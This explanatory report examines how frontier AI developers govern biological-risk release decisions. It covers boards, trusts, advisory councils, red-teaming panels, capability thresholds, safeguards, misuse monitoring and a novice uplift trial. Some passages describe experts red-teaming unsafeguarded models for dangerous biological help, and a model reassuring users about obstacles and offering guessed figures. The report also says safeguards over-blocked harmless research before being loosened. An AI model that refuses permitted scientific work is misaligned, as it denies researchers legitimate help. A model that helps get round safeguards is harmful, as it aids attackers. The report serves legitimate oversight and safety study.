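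The board's best-known attempt to use its authority supports his scepticism. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Delaying one model is much milder than dismissing a popular chief executive, and commitments to two states now support the committee. But a director who wants to stop a valuable release would still need support from staff and investors as well as the legal power to do it.

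### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the directors but do not vote on the company's decisions. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic wanted a structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors profit. It became a public benefit corporation and then added the Trust.

Anthropic explains the reasoning by describing an ordinary corporation, where stockholders elect and can remove directors, directors have legal duties to stockholders, and companies often pay directors in shares so that they gain when stockholders do. The Trust changes who elects and removes a majority of the board, but not necessarily how the company pays them, and a director who holds shares still gains from a successful release.

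According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, the Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T. This stock carries no right to profits, but it generally allows the Trust to elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

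The word "authorised" can matter, because the Trust does not have a working majority if it leaves a seat empty. On 7 October 2026, before the prospectus became public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with seven seats, four of them belonging to the Trust. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

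The trustees also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and wait for the new board to overrule him. A launch takes one day, so the power to replace directors is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a particular model.

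Trustees have some influence between elections. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. In this role a trustee resembles a council member, but directors have more reason to listen to a trustee than to an adviser who can only resign, because they know the Trust can remove them or their colleagues.

It is harder to establish who can overrule or remove the trustees. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public and presumed that it let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees with special voting shares join them.

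The founders' control is not permanent. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 consecutive days. After the transition, the founders' special share and the employees' special shares disappear. The Trust would keep its power to elect most of the board and would then have more influence over the company's governance than any other single party. Replacing directors could take longer, though, because they would by then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

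The trustees' expertise matters more in that case. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic intends to have five trustees. The company wants people who know fields such as national security, social enterprise, AI safety and public policy, but its list does not include biology. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, which involves disease but not usually deliberate attacks. Recent appointees have come from other fields and include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

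Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan is probably closer to biology than any of the former security officials at Anthropic, but his work is making medicines, not defending against weapons. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety questions.

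### One person in two posts

Richard Fontaine is both a trustee and a member of Anthropic's advisory council. Anthropic disclosed this in its list of council members, where his entry begins with his place on the Trust.

Holding both posts can make each more useful. A trustee who hears on the council how the company works with defence and intelligence agencies will know more when choosing directors and depend less on what management decides to report. The other council members also gain a colleague with some real power.

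But the two jobs can conflict, because Fontaine might have to judge a project he had recommended. As a council member, he helps Anthropic find government uses for its models and build partnerships, and as a trustee, he helps choose the directors who should stop the company if one of those partnerships becomes dangerous. Payment could make this worse, because the prospectus describes trustees as "financially disinterested". If council members receive a fee, the company should explain how a trustee can take one and remain disinterested. If the council seat is unpaid, only the smaller problem remains, which is a trustee's loyalty to a project he helped to shape.

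Jason Matheny, one of the Trust's first members, avoided a similar conflict by stepping down in December 2023. He was then chief executive of RAND, and Anthropic said he wanted to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He had run the US intelligence community's research agency and earlier worked at a university biosecurity centre, so he probably knew more about biological threats than any other former official in Anthropic's governance.

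The explanation is plausible. RAND does much research for the US government, including on AI policy, so it would have been awkward for a trustee of an AI company to lead it. There is no public evidence of a disagreement with Anthropic. Fontaine's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, also publishes on AI and national security, so the same concern could apply to him, although RAND's closer ties to government made Matheny's conflict more direct. The episode shows that such people are hard to recruit, because experts whom governments consult about biological threats often have jobs that conflict with overseeing an AI company. In this case, avoiding the conflict meant that the Trust lost the relevant expertise.

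### From test results to launch

The posts matter at different points in a release. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might reach High in biology. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what happens next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, still refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of deployment decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so some steps may have changed.

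Employees first run a set of automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that should affect how others interpret them. Employees have most influence at this stage, because they choose the questions and decide which odd results deserve attention. A contractor can have similar influence over the part of the testing the company hired them to do. Directors do not take part, and an adviser who has not been asked to help may not know the tests are under way.

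The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leaders for one-year terms. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. Its chair makes the group's final decision.

An outside expert in biodefence has the best opportunity here. The group may ask for independent opinions on the evidence, and OpenAI gives biological risk as an example of the expertise it might want. But the group does not have to ask, and in the later document OpenAI again says only that it "may" seek outside input. An expert who believes the tests have missed something has no right to see them or to send the group a dissenting opinion.

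The framework also affects which former officials are useful. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three areas that could delay a release: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A cyber commander such as Nakasone has direct experience of one of these. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. According to the later framework, outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Someone who had run the nuclear weapons complex would have less to contribute to most of OpenAI's release decisions, but could help the company work with the agencies that hold that information.

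If the model has reached High, employees write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways someone could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to get round its refusals, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Former biodefence officials could test the last claim in particular. Someone who has tracked foreign weapons programmes would know how a state can buy what it needs through an ordinary-looking laboratory or company, and could judge whether OpenAI's customer checks would detect such a buyer.

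The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The group only makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". This step matters most when comparing the posts, because every employee, contractor and adviser involved before it has contributed evidence or an opinion, while the person who decides has an interest in launching the product.

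Directors are involved last. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The memorandum with California instead refers to an approval right, which would make a release wait for the committee. If the board can only reverse a decision, the model may already be in use when the directors object, and someone could already have obtained dangerous help from it. California described the approval right as consistent with existing practice, so the committee may already have been approving major releases in advance. The contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general, should settle whether approval is required before release.

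When the model launches, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for deployment, but it can redact or summarise them. Employees, unlike outsiders, can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. They could therefore find out that the chief executive had gone against the group, and can then raise a concern through the company's internal procedure.

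Going public is riskier for employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now bars retaliation against employees who assess serious AI risks and report certain dangers to the authorities. Because the law is written for employees, it may not protect outside advisers.

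Management also decides at Anthropic. Under the safety framework it published in 2024, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Trust. A trustee would therefore have learned of the decision but would not have had to approve it.

### Theranos, Google and Axon

Three older cases outside frontier AI show what can happen to directors and advisers when something is wrong.

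Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2014 its board included William Perry, a former defence secretary; George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state; Gary Roughead, a retired admiral; and James Mattis, a retired Marine general who later became defence secretary. The board also included Bill Frist, a former senator who had been a transplant surgeon, and William Foege, who had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but none of these directors specialised in laboratory diagnostics.

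Tyler Shultz, a junior employee and George Shultz's grandson, discovered that Theranos's devices gave unreliable results and that the company was mishandling its quality checks. In 2014 he told the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and his grandfather. Holmes's deputy dismissed the complaint, and George Shultz believed Holmes. Tyler Shultz resigned and later became a source for John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, who reported in October 2015 that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had not known this while he was a director.

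After the newspaper report, Theranos moved several of the famous directors to an advisory "board of counselors", and in 2016 it set up a board of medical experts. By then federal inspectors had found failings that put patients at immediate risk. The company closed in 2018, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

Theranos's directors had a legal duty to supervise Holmes and could have demanded an independent check. They had less power than a normal board, since Holmes controlled almost all the stockholder votes and could have replaced them. Still, investors would have found it hard to ignore the directors resigning together. But the directors lacked the knowledge to see that a check was necessary. Their reputations may even have done harm by leading investors and partners to assume that they had looked closely.

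An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a famous general and letting outsiders assume that he had assessed its biological safeguards. But the comparison is limited, because Theranos was hiding a product that did not work, whereas a frontier developer has to worry that its model will be too helpful to a malicious user. A sceptical Theranos director could also have sent the same person's blood to two laboratories and compared the results, and no test of uplift is that simple. Frontier developers do let government institutes examine some of their models, which makes it harder to mislead a board about what a model can do.

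Google's outside council on AI ethics closed before it could give any advice. Google announced it on 26 March 2019. Its eight members, who were to meet four times that year, included William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her positions on transgender people and immigration, and critics outside the company asked what the council could change. Google dissolved it on 4 April. The council existed only at Google's discretion, so the company could close it in a day, and no product decision depended on its approval.

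That case is weak evidence about whether a company listens to advice, because the dispute was over who should give it. A council of former security officials is also less likely to provoke the same reaction among the government customers it is partly meant to reassure. But employees might object. Some Google employees had opposed the company's work for the Pentagon the year before, and a developer that appoints military advisers could lose staff whose skills it needs for safety testing.

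Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is the closest parallel. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and for several years took at least some of its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to for the time being. The board later spent about a year considering a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial.

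Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the one the board had just rejected. Board members had learned of the announcement shortly before and pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the twelve resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

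Unlike Theranos's directors, Axon's advisers understood the product, had studied the proposal in detail, and reached a clear view before the company acted. Smith had the power to ignore their advice and did so. Yet the project stopped once they resigned, probably because they were free to say publicly what they had advised. If they had signed strict confidentiality agreements, Axon might have announced a change in the board's membership and continued the project.

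An adviser on biological risk would find it harder to do the same. Most people can understand the objection to an armed drone in a school, but an adviser who resigns because a model helps with a particular step in making a pathogen cannot describe that step without creating the danger they are warning about. If they said only that they disagreed with a release, the public would have to judge the dispute mainly by their reputation. A retired official with a famous name could be more useful in this respect than a better-informed scientist.

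It is hard to know whether a frontier developer has overruled its advisers in the same way since 2025. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and an outside expert's opinion is only part of the evidence the group considers. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it launches a major model, but it does not promise to publish a recommendation that its leaders rejected. Anthropic has not committed to publishing its council's advice. If either company had overruled a former official on a biological risk, the public would probably learn of it only from a resignation, a leak or a lawsuit.

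In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its main model, over safety concerns. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part. The researchers had no vote on the release and managers could dismiss them, but they knew the model and the company listened to them.

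## How biodefence knowledge enters a company's safety decisions

Most of the biological expertise behind frontier developers' safety decisions seems to come from employees, contractors and members of temporary expert panels, rather than from boards or advisory councils. They do most of their work before a release decision reaches the chief executive. Biodefence experience can help at every step as the company chooses a threat model and tests, asks specialists to probe the model, compares the results with a capability threshold, picks safeguards and, after release, watches for misuse.

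### Building the threat model

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical stages of a biological attack. Someone forms a harmful intention and an idea, turns the idea into biological data and the data into a live organism, grows and tests the organism, and releases it. An AI model might help a great deal at one stage and not at all at another. To judge whether the help matters, a company needs to know which stages have stopped people before.

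Two cases show why assessing biological threats takes specialist knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own premises and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon. In 2001 someone mailed a lethal biological agent to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could be tried.

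One likely reason for the difference is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. A scientist who has handled similar material for years can tell when a step has gone wrong, while a newcomer with the same instructions may not notice. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot that only supplies facts adds less danger than it first seems to. A model that can suggest a correction from a photograph of a failed experiment adds more. But poor management or the need for secrecy may also have held Aum Shinrikyo back, and a chatbot would do little about either. A specialist who knows the details of old cases can help a company decide which explanation to plan for.

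According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company worked from early on with academic researchers and experts in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism on its threat model, capability tests and rules for using its models. OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many had worked in government biodefence.

### Choosing the tests

A company cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every test uses a substitute task for part of the work. The biodefence specialist's job is to choose tasks that volunteers would fail for the same reasons they would fail in a real attempt.

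Outside organisations helped build the biology tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release and Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied two harder tests on designing biological sequences, and 57 skilled people had also taken one of them.

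Answering questions well is different from getting an experiment to work, but a reader without laboratory experience might conclude from the virology scores that the model is a better virologist than the experts. Anthropic has met this problem in its own tests and plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. A general or a cyber officer would have no reason to suspect that a high-scoring design might fail in the laboratory.

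Contractors have done this work since the first uplift studies. Peppin and colleagues compared four early studies, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, took part in three of them, run by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024, which may explain why Deloitte's name now appears on Anthropic's virology tasks. Through such contracts, a consultant who never meets the board can influence a biological safety decision more than a famous adviser does. But if three organisations rely on one consultancy, they may all adopt its assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

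Employees also do some of the work. OpenAI used trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to create and check its test data. It also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to study how AI might help with physical laboratory work.

### Specialists probe the model

Automated tests use fixed questions, whereas in red-teaming people work with the model freely and try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 used a panel of experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, so biodefence specialists take part at this stage.

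The experts generally used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They developed catastrophic scenarios with it and then scored how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median score of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. On a separate scale, the experts judged most of the scenarios largely feasible. No expert has yet scored a Claude model at the level of a world-leading expert.

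Their comments are probably more useful than the scores. The model tended to start with an optimistic plan and reassure users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses. People who knew the field caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. The same flaw might ruin a novice's project but delay an expert by only ten minutes.

A defensive exercise gave a more worrying result. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants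 thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The firm and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, although the specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems. The exercise involved only planning, and five teams is a very small sample.

Finding the right people for red-teaming is difficult because, according to OpenAI, most people who are good at getting round a model's safeguards cannot judge how harmful a biological answer is, and most biologists do not know how to get round safeguards. OpenAI uses both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. A former biodefence official would fit into such a pair but could not do its work alone.

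### OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

The company then decides whether the evidence puts the model over a threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help.

A month later, as a precaution, OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic had likewise applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for that model and Claude Sonnet 4.

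Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The definitions in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 are as follows:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- **CB-2** covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

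CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High, since both concern people with basic training and known threats.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its strongest models do. Its finding on CB-2 is firmer and depends heavily on expert red-teaming. Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed.

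Anthropic made both judgments itself. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and the research organisation METR, tested the model before release. They did not decide which threshold it had reached. OpenAI also gets evidence from outside experts but makes the decision itself.

The company also writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people trying to develop new weapons, and later narrowed the question to whether it could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes this threshold among its recent updates. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new version "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and objected to Anthropic calling the change a clarification. He also thought Anthropic was presuming that a lack of top specialists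 is the only obstacle that matters.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. Under the earlier wording of CB-2, that finding might have been enough for the model to reach the threshold. Whether the new wording is better depends partly on whether past weapons programmes stalled because they lacked a brilliant scientist or because they lacked enough competent staff, time and equipment. Someone who has studied those programmes could tell Anthropic whether CB-2 describes the real barrier. A specialist would probably have more influence by helping to write the definition than by assessing another model against it.

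### Choosing safeguards and watching for misuse

For models that it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses automated classifiers that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controls who can get an exemption, pays people who report weaknesses, gathers intelligence on attackers, prepares to respond quickly when someone gets round the safeguards, and protects the models' weights from theft. Cyber officers can help with several of these, but someone who knows biology has to decide what the classifiers should block.

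Anthropic has two versions of its biological safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper and less capable than Opus 5.5, has a narrower set meant to block help with known weapons, according to Anthropic. Opus 5.5 has an expanded set that also restricts research biology with both good and harmful uses, and the company accepts that this will turn away some honest scientists.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Vetted life scientists can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer of these restrictions.

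A biodefence specialist can help a company decide more precisely which information its models should withhold. Most questions about dangerous diseases come from students, doctors and researchers, and most answers are in textbooks. The specialist knows which few details are hard to find or hard to get right, so the company can protect those and release the rest. For the general public, OpenAI trains its models to give high-level explanations but not detailed instructions or help with failed laboratory work. Someone still has to judge when an explanation becomes an instruction, and that point differs between fields of biology.

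After releasing a model, OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious biological activity across its products. If an answer seems unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and a person may also review the case. OpenAI can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in the worst cases, inform the police.

Dangerous users are hard to pick out because they are very rare. Suppose that 10 million people ask biology questions and 10 of them have harmful intentions. A monitor that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100,000 innocent people. These numbers are invented, but any search for rare attackers has this problem, and intelligence analysts have long experience of it. Analysts look for combinations of weak signs, such as questions that do not fit the project a user describes. An analyst who also knows how laboratories work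 would be quicker to dismiss the harmless cases.

### A trial with 153 novices

Each of these decisions depends on how much a model helps someone with laboratory work. The best public evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represent the laboratory work of making a virus. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

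The researchers gave 76 participants only the internet. The other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them written procedures, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

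The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily explain this difference of one person.

The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

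Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) and 2.62. The probability that AI access helped at all was 85.5%.

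The trial was large for its kind, but still too small to rule out an effect from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some causes of the weak effect may be temporary. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Many participants made limited use of the tools they had, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful source, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Newer models are better at biology, and people are getting used to working with them. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

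In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also gave outside experts a more clearly defined role than most companies do. Its advisory board included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the trial.

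### What the uncertainty means over five steps

A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty that interval leaves. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice with only the internet has a 50% chance of completing each. The steps are independent, and failure at any step ends the project. The novice's chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. Now suppose a model multiplies the chance at every step by the same factor, with each chance capped at 100%.

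| Effect of the model at each step | Chance per step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 3.1% |
| 1.4-fold, close to the trial's estimate | 70% | 16.8% |
| 0.74-fold, the lower bound | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2.62-fold, the upper bound | 100% (capped) | 100% |

The trial's results are therefore consistent with a model that makes this imaginary project much less likely to succeed, and with one that makes success certain. Even under the modest central estimate, the overall chance of success rises more than fivefold, because the effect compounds with each step.

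These assumptions are crude. Real steps are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at several of them. A model also wouldn't help equally with every step, and its effect is unlikely to be at the upper or lower bound on all five at once. The trial's results suggest that multiplying exaggerates the effect. Three steps at 1.4-fold each would give a 2.7-fold increase, but Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.32-fold increase for completing their three core tasks, again with a wide interval.

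A novice's baseline chance of success matters just as much. If it is 10% at each step instead of 50%, the chance of completing all five steps is 0.001%. A 1.4-fold effect raises that to about 0.005%, and even the upper bound raises it only to 0.12%. A company cannot learn from any current trial which baseline is right for a real attack, because testing a real attack would be unethical. Someone has to estimate how hard each step is, which steps depend on one another and where a model would help most. Biodefence knowledge could change a decision most through these estimates, but it is also hardest to check there.

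### The sceptics' case

Peppin and colleagues argued in December 2024 that the evidence did not support the popular fear of AI and biological weapons. The earliest study they reviewed had groups of students plan an attack with chatbots, but did not compare them with students who had only the internet. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for others to judge it.

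Their second argument was that information is only an early part of an attack, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. By some estimates, about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of an attack and pay more attention to AI tools made for biology. Some of the group worked at Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models and would bear some of the cost of strict rules. Others came from universities and an independent research institute, and the weaknesses the group found in the studies were real.

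The first argument is weaker now than when it was made, because the studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current models are far better at virology questions than the experts who took the same test. Failing to find significant uplift among 45 people was also never good evidence that there was none, since even the much larger Hong trial had low statistical power.

Their second argument has held up better. Hong and colleagues gave novices stronger models, a free laboratory and eight weeks, and very few finished the core tasks. Sceptics can cite the 5.2% success rate with AI, while people who are more worried can cite the AI group's better results on 21 of the 22 steps.

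OpenAI replies to this kind of scepticism that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It admits that its assessments depend on assumptions about weapons-making that are hard to test. Its argument for caution is reasonable, because a mistake could kill a great many people. But it does not show how much caution is enough, and blocking too much can also harm people if it delays a vaccine or a drug. The current evidence seems strong enough to justify safeguards on the most capable models, but too weak for a confident estimate of the risk.

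### Where specialists can be wrong

A biodefence career spent on state weapons programmes is good preparation for judging CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team, but it may be misleading for CB-1 and OpenAI's High, where the person of concern has basic training and might be working alone.

Knowledge also goes out of date. Before the trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, according to Hong and colleagues. The true figure was about a fifth of that. The researchers, however, underestimated novices' ability to grow cells. They expected it to be hard because people have traditionally learned it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Someone who trained thirty years ago may overestimate how hard such skills are to learn now that anyone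 can watch a video.

Other experts cannot criticise advice that rests on classified information, so if that information is wrong or outdated, the mistake may stay in the company's threat model for a long time.

Specialists with similar backgrounds can also disagree about the same model. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to assess Mythos 5.1, two found it about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a score of 0.

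## The channel between companies and governments

A frontier developer can learn from its own tests that a model helps with part of a weapons project, but it usually cannot find out whether anyone is attempting that project. An intelligence agency may know this, but it can rarely examine a model before release unless the developer provides access. A former official who knows both sides can help them exchange information, within the limits of secrecy law.

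### What a go-between can do

The simplest help a former official should be able to give a company is to tell it which office can act on a worrying result in biology and which could only pass it on. The company could take the result to the health department, the Pentagon, the FBI or the White House. The United States has never had one agency responsible for biosecurity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, and the field includes laboratory security, parts of public health and international diplomacy.

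The finding also has to reach that office in a form it can use. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had misused its models in biology, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 influenza adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. Panjabi thinks the useful question is what the model could and could not help the person do, but that most people who read such a disclosure either become alarmed or assume the safeguards worked. To answer that question, a company might report which experimental problem the model had solved, whether the user had a laboratory and whether they had tried to order DNA. An agency could then decide whether to warn a supplier, open an investigation or do nothing.

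Agreeing triggers in advance, as Panjabi wants, would speed this up. For example, if someone proved that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, he would expand screening at DNA suppliers and at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. If agencies adopted such triggers, a former official could tell them at once which response a new finding required.

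Former officials can also help set up tests that involve classified information. Both sides need staff with clearances, computers approved for secret data and an agreement on who may see the results. Someone who has arranged this from inside an agency knows which approvals take longest. Rules limit when a former official may contact old colleagues on a company's behalf, so some of this help has to be limited to advising the company itself.

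### Secrecy after leaving office

The nondisclosure agreement that people sign to get a US security clearance lasts for life unless the government releases them from it, and breaking it can be a crime. If an adviser urges a company to test one biological technique and ignore another for classified reasons, the advice itself may hint at those reasons.

A former official's security clearance normally lapses when the job ends, unless an agency or an approved employer sponsors a new one. A current clearance means that the government considers someone trustworthy, but Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set two further conditions for seeing classified information. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and must need that particular information for authorised government work, a condition known as "need to know". A retired general with a top secret clearance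 therefore has no right to the latest intelligence on a foreign weapons programme just because it would improve his advice to OpenAI. The order let agencies waive the need to know for some former presidential appointees, but only for documents they had handled in office.

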